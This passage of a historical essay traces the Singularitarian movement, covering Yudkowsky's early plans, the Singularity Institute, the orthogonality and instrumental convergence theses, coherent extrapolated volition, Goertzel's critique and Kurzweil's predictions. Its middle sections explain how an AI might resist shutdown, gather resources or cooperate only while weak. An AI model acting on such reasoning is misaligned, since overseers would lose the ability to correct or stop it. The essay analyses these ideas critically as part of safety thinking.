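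The institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for the final run. It would also keep a small laboratory in its basement with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could use these to develop nanotechnology in a few days. Tiny machines would then spread secretly around the world until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. When an admirer, John Grigg, remarked that this might upset those in power, Yudkowsky replied that he knew, and that he was writing about the problem at greater length. The plan met Globalism's requirement that everybody share the outcome, but it gave very few people a say in it.

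Yudkowsky also prepared for legal trouble. He thought a complete American ban on AI research was unlikely, but suggested keeping copies of the work in several countries and being ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If that failed, the programmers could work secretly and anonymously. These plans were consistent with his earlier warning that bans drive research abroad and into secrecy.

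He set out a rule for choosing between actions. Multiply the probability of each possible future by its value, and add up the results:

value of an action = Σ (probability of each future × value of that future)

In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. A more cautious action lowers these chances to 20% and 45%. If the war is as bad as the Singularity is good, the cautious action scores 0.25 and the other 0.20. The cautious action scores higher whenever the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good.

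The rule is sound, but the example has only one entry for "Singularity" and none for a superintelligence that kills everyone. He defined failure as an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented the Singularity for good. This definition has the same gap, because a superintelligence that wiped out humanity and survived would not strictly have counted.

### The Singularity Institute

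Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would get the work started, with $300,000 available to keep it going for three years. He did not want to run the organisation because he thought he lacked the personality for it. On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins. According to Timelines, its official purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Brian Atkins became a director and Yudkowsky a research fellow.

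By then Yudkowsky had changed his mind and thought that a small private team might build the seed AI without an industry or many volunteers behind it. In May he had released a new version of his technical design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". In September, eight months after publishing the Plan, he marked large parts of it as obsolete. The institute still began developing Flare in July 2001, but cancelled it in 2003.

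In spring 2001 the Singularity Institute gained tax-exempt status, which let American donors deduct their gifts. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, reported that the new charity's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building and teaching the first AI to surpass humans. The charity was also beginning to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects.

A second mailing list, SL4, had started in February 2000. Its name stood for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person can think about comfortably. Worley's FAQ directed newcomers there with their questions. Worley reported that Singularitarians expected the Singularity by about 2030, and that most agreed that if it had not happened by then, a disaster had probably prevented it. Worley advised frightened readers to help make the necessary technologies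 safe rather than block the work.

### Authority and the charge of being a cult

In September 2000 the futurist John Smart asked for a vote on whether members should call themselves "Singularitarians" or "Singularians". Grigg suggested "Eliezerarians" on the Extropians' list, and Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap. "This is not a cult," Yudkowsky wrote, adding that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian and that Grigg should read the principle of Independence. When the writer Damien Broderick proposed naming the group after Vinge, Yudkowsky answered that the Singularity was not about the people who invented or promoted it, and that nobody cared what he or Vinge thought unless one of them happened to be right.

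Natasha Vita-More (2000), a leading Extropian, then asked whether the institute meant to do research or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He said he and his colleagues had refined their analysis until they knew their course was significantly more promising than any other available. Atkins added that Smart was handling conferences and spreading the idea.

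Yudkowsky was right that he could not give anyone orders. He had invited people to reject his principles, and critics were arguing with him on the Extropians' list. But he had written the movement's definition and its plan, and he decided who could join its private list. His claim to know the best course was hard to reconcile with his view that people were probably wrong about the deepest questions.

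A month later a contributor to the same list defended donations to the Extropy Institute, the Extropians' organisation, by counting lives. The contributor reckoned that if the institute's existence made the Singularity happen four days sooner, that was equivalent to saving six lives for every ten dollars, which the Red Cross could not match. At 150,000 deaths a day, four days come to 600,000 lives, so the figure implies a cost of a million dollars. A reader who signed as Samantha replied, in a message that Atkins quoted, that she hoped this was a joke and that it was not at all clear that reaching the Singularity would save billions of lives rather than destroy them.

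## The argument that a superintelligence will not be good by default, 2001 to 2012

When Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he expected a superintelligence to be ethical without anyone's help. Four years later he wrote that the hard part of building one was keeping it from wiping out humanity. His reasons for changing his mind became the core of the case for alignment research.

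### From "supermorality" to a backup plan

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, a 2008 blog post in a series about his own mistakes, Yudkowsky recalls his parents telling him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence. He decided that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality", because he had worked out his own ethics by thinking and because nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. But the chimpanzee example shows only that some moral reasoning requires intelligence, not that intelligence is enough.

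In December 1996, Yudkowsky set out a more careful argument in a mailing-list message. He argued that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to fetch a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. A good thinker checks these justifications, because the walk is pointless if there is already a tissue within reach. A far better thinker would check all its goals and eventually look for one that justified itself. Yudkowsky called this goal the Meaning of Life and saw no reason why it should differ from one mind to another. A superintelligence that hadn't found it yet would make finding it an interim goal. He concluded that "the Powers", his name for superintelligences, "will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

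In the same message he admitted that this depended on whether such a Meaning could override the goals built into the mind, but he did not show that it could. He also thought that building in safety rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics might backfire badly.

In 1997 he tried to prove that building a superintelligence was right whatever the truth about morality. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of the 2008 posts, reconstructs the proof. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and V(a) the value of an action a if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. Then

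value of a = p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect any choice. People can therefore act as if life has a meaning, and since they have failed to find it, they should build a mind that can.

Yudkowsky was wrong to set the second term to zero. He had assumed that if no argument could persuade every possible mind, then nothing would be worth anything to anyone. But people who learned that the universe had no built-in purpose would still prefer to stay alive. Once that preference is counted, the term differs between actions, and a hasty project that might kill everyone scores worse than a careful one.

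Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, when he wondered whether some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, would presumably want to live either way. Yudkowsky considered this a small flaw in a good theory and decided to fix it with a backup morality, which programmers would write into the AI in case superintelligences found no motives in pure logic. He then had to consider, for the first time, how to put a moral goal into code.

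### *Creating Friendly AI*

The backup plan became a long technical document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which split the work of designing a Friendly AI into three parts. "Content" means getting particular decisions right, "acquisition" means being able to learn what is right, and "structure" means wanting to learn it. Yudkowsky reasoned that programmers would certainly make mistakes about content, so they needed a system that wanted to find and fix those mistakes.

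He had little patience with plans to restrain an AI against its will. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He thought the fear of a power-hungry machine came from treating it like a person. People evolved a tendency to abuse power, but an AI would have one only if something put it there. The same reasoning counts against expecting kindness from an AI, because human kindness also comes partly from evolution.

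He wanted designers of Friendly AI to be cautious in the way engineers are. A cautious forecaster estimating a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. In his view, designers should likewise assume a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, an AI that already has nanotechnology and can hide its thoughts, and no chance to correct a fatal error.

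He still opposed regulation and bans. He argued that a law could demand visible features but not understanding, just as a law requiring tidy programs would produce programs that only looked tidy. In his view, people who wanted to give up AI altogether were assuming humanity could act as one, and he suggested they first try abolishing nuclear weapons everywhere as a test.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky criticises himself for changing so little at this stage. He had dropped the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, yet he still planned to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. Having a backup plan let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without rethinking his strategy. In 2008 he still thought governments would probably handle Friendly AI badly, but he had come to think he had been wrong to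 expect better from science and private industry.

### The change of mind in 2003

*Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates the final break to 2003. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the break came from a science-fiction story that Yudkowsky never finished. The story involved a device that had no thoughts but made a chosen outcome happen through a physical effect that worked across time. He had already compared human intelligence with natural selection, and the device gave him a third example. He saw that each one "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

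This mattered because the word "goal" had misled him. It made him picture someone who wants things, so it seemed natural to ask whether someone wiser would want better things. That question makes no sense for a device that only brings about an outcome. He now pictured an AI as a model that assigns a probability, P, to each possible result of an action, combined with a "utility function", U, that scores those results. The AI chooses between actions by the same rule he had used for his own choices in *The Plan to Singularity*. A more intelligent system has a better P and searches through more actions, but neither change affects U.

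He also realised that his 1997 design would have destroyed humanity. While looking for its purpose, the machine would have turned everything in reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

This account comes from memory, and Yudkowsky warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even the years, though the 1996 message confirms where he started. He changed his picture of what intelligence is without learning anything new about real AI systems, since nobody had built the kind he was worried about. His argument therefore depends on how well that picture fits. A reader named Roko objected under the 2008 post that human minds do not work like this, and Yudkowsky agreed that people do not maximise a utility function. An AI might not divide neatly into a P and a U either.

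### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom told Yudkowsky in 1998 that a mind would keep whatever values its makers gave it. He later published the standard version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He called its first part the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and the name compares intelligence and goals to two axes of a graph along which a point can move independently.

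Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could use that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi for ever. To show why this seems odd, he borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Covers of old science-fiction magazines showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman, without asking what a giant insect would find attractive. People make a similar mistake if they assume that any intelligent mind must value kindness.

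The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked.

The argument has persuaded some people of this point, though they reject its conclusion. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

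### Instrumental convergence

The second part of the argument, the instrumental convergence thesis, gives a reason to worry even about an AI whose only goal is to calculate pi. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had described several in 2008 and named them "basic drives". Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people have a good reason to file a tax return but no drive to do so.

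Bostrom discusses five of these intermediate goals and gives exceptions to most of them.

| Intermediate goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can go on working towards its goal | A copy with the same goal would do the job as well |
| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with another goal would work for that instead | Changing the goal would win the trust of others |
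| Thinking better | Better decisions make success more likely | Good advice is available, or the improvement costs too much |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it is worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost anything | They are expensive to collect, or rivals already hold them |

Paperclips became the usual example after Bostrom used them in a 2003 paper, and one of his later versions shows that even a modest goal can cause trouble. Suppose a company tells a superintelligent agent to make 32 paperclips to a certain standard, and nothing else affects its score. It makes them and is 99.9% sure that they all meet the standard. Another inspection would catch and correct nine out of ten remaining faults, raising the figure to 99.99%, and the next would raise it to 99.999%. Each gain is a tenth of the previous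 one but never zero. An agent that cares only about the probability of success has no reason to stop inspecting unless some other action would raise that probability more.

The agent would harm people without hating them, because its inspections require better instruments and more computers, which need metal, energy and space that people need too. As Yudkowsky wrote in his challenge to Caplan, "you're made out of atoms that it can use to make paperclips". If the company switched the agent off, the agent would lose all its future inspections, so preventing the shutdown also improves its score.

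A small penalty for each inspection would prevent all this, provided it measured the right thing. If every inspection took 0.00001 off the score, the agent would carry out the first, which gains 0.0009, and the second, which gains 0.00009, but skip the third, which gains only 0.000009. If the penalty covered only electricity, however, the agent could still choose an inspection that uses little electricity and poisons a river. To rule out every such case, the designers would have to include everything people care about, which is the problem they started with.

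Yudkowsky had discussed a similar case in 2001, in which an AI converts the Solar System into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. He argued that everyone who hears the story immediately recognises the AI's behaviour as unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood human judgement might need no special restrictions. His later view of intelligence implies that this argument is incomplete. An AI's knowledge of what people meant is part of its model of the world, and the AI will act on that knowledge only if its utility function gives it a reason to.

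Sensible goals can also fail. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and movements, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected in another post, *Magical Categories*, that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also give it reliable recognition of human expressions. That would prevent the smiley faces, but a machine with perfect recognition could still make people smile by drugging them. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged an error in the technical part of his proposal.

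### From possible to likely

Together, the two theses show that intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour and that an agent can do great harm without any wish to. They do not show that harm is likely. For a disaster of this kind to happen, the makers must give the system a goal that is wrong in some important way, the system must gain enough power that people can't stop it, and its best plan must then involve hurting them. The chance of all three is

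P(wrong goal) × P(power, given a wrong goal) × P(harm, given both)

The product of these three probabilities is about 73% if each is 90%, but under 3% if each is 30%. The orthogonality thesis shows only that the first is above zero, and instrumental convergence is a reason to think the third is high. Neither helps much in estimating the second, which depends largely on how fast takeoff is and whether the system has rivals. Bostrom warned that competition between superintelligences could change his conclusions in ways nobody yet understood.

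He did offer one reason to expect wrong goals, which is that a machine that calculates pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. But companies don't choose products only because they are easy to make, and nobody has much use for a machine that only calculates pi. The more realistic worry is that developers will try to give a machine good goals and end up with goals that are close but not the same. Researchers could test this only years later, in experiments on trained models.

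### Would a wiser mind see moral truth?

Moral realists believe that moral facts exist regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist can argue that a superintelligence would be better than people at discovering facts, including moral ones. The realist can add a claim that philosophers call "moral internalism", that anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong has a motive not to do it. If both claims are true, a machine would become good by coming to understand morality.

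Bostrom replies that even if all this is true, a machine could still be dangerous. It might be superb at planning but lack whatever ability people need to grasp moral facts. Or it might grasp them but have some stronger desire. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit may be right that this is irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning.

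In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues that AIs need not all arrive at the same moral principle. He reasons that a mind is a physical system, and an argument changes its behaviour only if it responds to that kind of argument. For any moral argument, one could in principle build a machine that follows every step and then does something else.

A moral realist can reply that developers are not trying to build every possible mind. They want machines that respond to reasons, and a machine that drops false beliefs about chemistry when it sees the evidence might also drop bad values. This is a fair reply, but a realist who makes it can no longer claim that intelligence alone is enough to make a machine good. The machine would be good because its developers had built it to care about moral reasons, and they could fail to do that.

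Education can make people better even if the orthogonality thesis is true, because most people already have some sympathy for others, and learning can show them what that sympathy requires. A machine might have no such sympathy, in which case learning could not improve it in this way. Wood later gave four objections of his own to relying on "superethics". Kurzweil had a different reason for expecting machines to share human values, which was that people would merge with them.

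### Coherent extrapolated volition

If a superintelligence's values have to come from its makers, the makers need to decide which values to give it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

Yudkowsky explained the idea with an example about a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond he wants. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to apply this reasoning to everybody. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

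The AI would consider how strong and clear people's preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI would do less when it couldn't predict people's wishes, when the wishes contradicted one another, or when people today would find the result hard to understand. It would need much more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

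The proposal still contains no fixed list of rules, but the AI now takes its standard from human wishes. Yudkowsky had earlier expected it to discover a truth that binds every mind. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes his own picture of a good outcome, in which a superintelligence sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more. He adds that he is "barred" from programming this in directly.

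The proposal covers only what the AI should aim for. Yudkowsky thought choosing a goal was easier than giving any goal to a self-improving system without causing a catastrophe. An AI would also work out people's wishes only if it already had that goal. He expected the details to change, and wrote that the essay should stay current until late June 2004, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight". He then added that the insight had taken two days.

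Nobody knows whether people would want the same things if they were wiser, or how an AI could check its answer. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has argued that it would be hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, even if it obeyed them and did not take them too literally.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel knew the Singularity Institute well. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it came out, the institute had helped fund his OpenCog project in 2008, and for a time he had been its Director of Research, although he directed only OpenCog. When he described his AGI work on his blog in 2010, commenters told him that building an AGI without proof of its Friendliness was much the same as killing everyone, and one compared it to the Holocaust.

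He replied that October. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he had never found a clear argument that this was likely, so he put one together himself from four premises:

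1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly develop values that have little room for people.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a takeoff too fast for people to stop is fairly likely.
4. Such a takeoff will probably end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

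Goertzel called the first premise "reasonably plausible", though he was not convinced. Even if true, it proves little, because developers don't pick minds at random. They build systems for human purposes and can test them along the way. So the argument depends on the other three premises, and he found them all weaker. He thought human values were robust, since they had changed throughout history and would go on changing. He thought a fast takeoff was very unlikely until a system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view on how such a takeoff would end.

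He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which might turn out to be wrong, and on a precise definition of "safety", which nobody has. He thought any AGI that ran on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. He considered coherent extrapolated volition a great science-fiction idea but "incredibly infeasible".

His alternative was to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study how they behaved. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect them from dangerous technologies. He was more worried about people misusing early AGIs than about a sudden takeoff. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he argued that delay would mean more deaths.

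Goertzel was right that a possible disaster is not the same as a likely one. But the case for danger does not depend on minds being picked at random, as Hibbard's proposal shows. He chose his proposed machine's goal thoughtfully and for good reasons, and the machine could still have gone badly wrong.

The experiments he wanted could also mislead researchers, because a weak AI that depends on people has a reason to cooperate with them whatever its final goal is. Bostrom warned in 2012 that such an AI might turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them. Good behaviour in a robot toddler would therefore be weak evidence of how a more powerful successor would behave, unless researchers could also find out what the toddler was aiming for. Still, experiments could reveal many ordinary mistakes, and gradual progress would leave time to correct them.

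Other developers argued that if they slowed down to work on safety, less careful projects would overtake them. Yudkowsky replied in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that losing a race felt real to these people in a way that causing six billion deaths did not. Even if he was right about how they felt, this does not answer their argument, because a careful project that finishes second may not protect anyone.

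The two sides wanted many of the same things. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, listing points on which he and Goertzel seemed to agree, including that involuntary death is bad, that technology could prevent it, and that humanity was on a risky course. The institute's summary of its case was also more cautious than the Scary Idea. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that a self-improving AI could become too powerful to stop, and that the result "could be disastrous" if its goals differed from ours.

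But the argument had already changed the institute's work. Goertzel pointed out that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should stop working on practical AGI and look for a provably safe design instead. Although the institute had set out to build the first superintelligence, its researchers were doing no practical AGI work by 2010.

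## Kurzweil's version and the division of the movement, 2005 to 2013

Ray Kurzweil made the Singularity famous. He was already a successful inventor, known for machines that read printed text aloud to blind people, when he published *The Singularity Is Near* in September 2005. The book became a bestseller. It predicted when the Singularity would happen and was hopeful about the outcome, and the Singularity it described was quite unlike the one that worried the Singularity Institute.

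### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil took up forecasting for business reasons. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he explains that most inventors fail because the market isn't ready for their product, even when it works. He began collecting figures on how quickly technologies improved so he could time his own projects. The figures for computing seemed to follow smooth curves, and Kurzweil (2001) presented the pattern as a general law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*.

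Kurzweil argues that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so improvement speeds up. Any single technique eventually reaches its limits, but by then people have a strong incentive to replace it. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, transistors took over, and integrated circuits followed. Kurzweil counts Moore's law as the fifth technique in a series that began with the machines that processed the 1890 American census. He adds that cheaper computing attracts more investment, so the growth rate itself rises.

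Kurzweil applies the law of accelerating returns only to information technologies. Some critics noted that razors had gone from one blade to two to four, and asked where the eight-blade razors were. He answered that razors were not (yet) an information technology.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) uses the human genome to show how people misjudge exponential growth. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it, and sceptics thought the rest would take a century or more. But if the amount sequenced doubles each year, the whole genome is finished in the fourteenth year. The Human Genome Project announced a finished sequence in 2003, thirteen years after it began.

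His best-known figure is that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. Call the rate in 2000 one year of progress per year, and suppose for simplicity that each decade runs from start to finish at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240. The total is

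10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The same method gives about 20 years for the whole of the twentieth century, which is why Kurzweil says the new century will bring a thousand times as much. The shortcut exaggerates, because the rate reaches 1,024 only at the very end of the century. If it rises smoothly instead, the total is

(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

The twentieth century then shrinks to about 14 years, so the ratio between the two centuries stays the same.

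The total depends much more on whether the doubling continues. Half of the 20,460 years of progress would come in the 2090s. If the rate levelled off in 2050, the century would contain about 2,200 such years, still an enormous amount but only a ninth of Kurzweil's figure.

It is also unclear what the sum counts, because "progress", unlike computing power per dollar, has no unit. Kurzweil measures it by the time between major innovations, which he puts at two billion years from the origin of life to cells and fourteen years from the personal computer to the World Wide Web. He combined fifteen lists of such milestones by different compilers and found a similar acceleration in all of them. Sceptics have raised several objections to his extrapolation, including that the compilers may simply have known more about recent events.

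Kurzweil writes that growth rates will stay finite and will only look vertical to people who have not enhanced their minds, so his Singularity is not a mathematical one. Growth stays finite even if its rate is itself growing exponentially, as in the equation dA/dt = A log A. He also places the present near the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable, but the knee's position depends on the scale of the graph.

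### The dates and the merger

In 2005 Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the computing power of a human brain by about 2010, and personal computers to do so by about 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a computer that could pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In that test, judges hold a typed conversation and try to tell the machine from a person. In 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029, with $20,000 going to a foundation of the winner's choice.

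Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by then people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. A billionfold increase is thirty doublings, or thirty years at the one doubling a year he assumes for information technology.

Kurzweil expects the merger to happen through nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. The biological part of a person's mind would stay much as it is, while the machine part would at least double in power every year. If the machine part began with a thousandth of the biological part's power, it would catch up in ten years and be a thousand times more powerful after twenty.

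Kurzweil also expects machines to redesign themselves in an accelerating cycle, as Good and Yudkowsky did. He uses this cycle to answer critics who had objected that progress could not continue accelerating because people would become too slow to keep up with it. He argues that machines will take over at that point and sustain the trend, whereas Yudkowsky expected the same event to break it. This difference explains why Kurzweil can put sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, while Yudkowsky planned for a takeoff that might last hours.

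Kurzweil's looser definition of "Singularitarian" required understanding the Singularity and reflecting on it, but no action. Yudkowsky's principles required working for the Singularity and for the benefit of others. Kurzweil called one chapter "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and his usage spread. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

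### Why Kurzweil expects machines to share human values

Kurzweil writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". He expects engineers to learn how intelligence works by scanning the brain and copying its methods, including those behind emotional and moral intelligence. The machines would also learn from everything people have written. Once people had merged with them, there would be no separate group of machines to fear.

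The strength of this argument depends on how people build the machines. A close copy of a kind person's brain might well be kind. But engineers could copy the brain's methods for recognising patterns and leave out whatever makes people care about each other, and the machine would still be very capable. Giving the machine people's writings about morality would not make it kind either, unless something in its design made it act on them.

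The merger comes too late to prevent this. Kurzweil expects machines to reach human level in 2029 and people to complete the merger around 2045, so a machine with bad goals could do its damage in between. Merging would also give more power to whoever merged, including people with bad intentions. This is partly why Vinge had given up his hope that enhanced humans would be safer than AI.

Kurzweil accepts some of this. He writes that the Singularity will "amplify the ability to act on our destructive inclinations", and that unaided humans will be unable to follow the machines' cycle of self-improvement. They could therefore hardly supervise the machines. He also admits that giving people the chance to enhance themselves may not remove the worry about superior minds, because some will want to stay as they are. He expects those people to depend on the goodwill of the machines, which will seem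 to them like "devoted servants".

In an imaginary conversation at the end of the chapter, a woman from 2004 called Molly asks what will happen if she refuses enhancement. George, a machine from 2048, promises her "reverence". Kurzweil adds that people already try to preserve the rain forest, and Molly replies that this is what she was afraid of. He points out that the biosphere makes up less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so the machines would give up very little by leaving it alone. That would matter to a machine that cared about people even slightly, but Bostrom's paperclip maker would have no reason to spare the biosphere.

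### His forecasting record

Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made many predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of them and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He complained that critics picked out a handful of failures and ignored the rest, which is a good reason to grade the whole list.

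But he graded generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people clipped iPods to their sleeves and bought jackets with pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he called this "essentially correct", partly reasoning that a chip with several processing cores contains several computers.

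Kurzweil also counts predictions as "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a year or two, because he had made them for decades rather than exact years. If a computer passes the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, he argues, Kapor will win their bet, but Kurzweil's view of the future will still have been right, because critics like Kapor thought he was wrong by centuries. This defence is fair in an argument about whether human-level AI is possible, but less useful to someone who wants to know when to expect it.

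Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, described in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the predictions into 172 statements and graded ten at random himself. Five were true to some extent, four were false to some extent, and he couldn't classify the last. He then recruited nine volunteers to mark statements on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. One of them, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172. To check that the busiest volunteers had not skewed the result, Armstrong also averaged across the nine people instead of across all their marks, and the result hardly changed. Malo Bourgon ran a separate assessment through a volunteering site called Youtopia.

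In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 assessors and 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. The assessors all agreed on only five predictions, which they judged false. Predictions about virtual reality did especially badly.

| Who judged | Year predicted | Statements | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
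| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% | 10% |

"Right" includes "essentially correct" in Kurzweil's row and "weakly true" in the other rows. "Wrong" includes "weakly false". "Neither" means partly correct in Kurzweil's row and undecided in the other rows. The last row does not add up to 100% because of rounding.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One assessor marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil 50% for a prediction that had failed. Many of the statements also depend on the same few trends, so a single mistake about computer hardware could count against him several times. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific,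 but told a reader that this was only a subjective impression. He called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

Kurzweil's record counts against the strong form of accelerating change. Computing did become much cheaper, as he expected, but he could not predict from that when people would wear computers or hold meetings in virtual reality. The record does not settle whether he is right to expect human-level AI by 2029. One reader who graded his earlier predictions thought he did much better on software than on hardware or biology. If so, his date for human-level AI deserves more trust than his date for the merger, which needs robots that can work inside the brain.

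### What Kurzweil holds now

Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in June 2024 and kept both dates. In 2026 he was advising Subsense, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces.

His reason for welcoming the merger has not changed much either. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says people have already put language and purpose into machines. "It did not come from Mars," he adds. "We created that." He regards AI as a way for people to expand who they are, and believes expanding how they think is what makes them human.

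The philosopher Susan Schneider takes a different view in the same article, warning that after too many changes to a brain, the person who remains may no longer be the one who started. People who enhance themselves could therefore end their own lives without knowing it. Kurzweil's answer is about humanity as a whole, which could go on expanding even if Schneider were right about each person who took part. But he also promises individuals that they will be able to live as long as they want, and that promise depends on whether they survive the process.

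### The Singularity Summits

Despite their differences, Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute worked together for several years. In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, started the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford University. The institute held it every year through 2012, later in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. Speakers included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the self-driving-car engineer Sebastian Thrun and the mathematician Stephen Wolfram. Kurzweil's fame drew an audience that the institute could introduce to Friendly AI.

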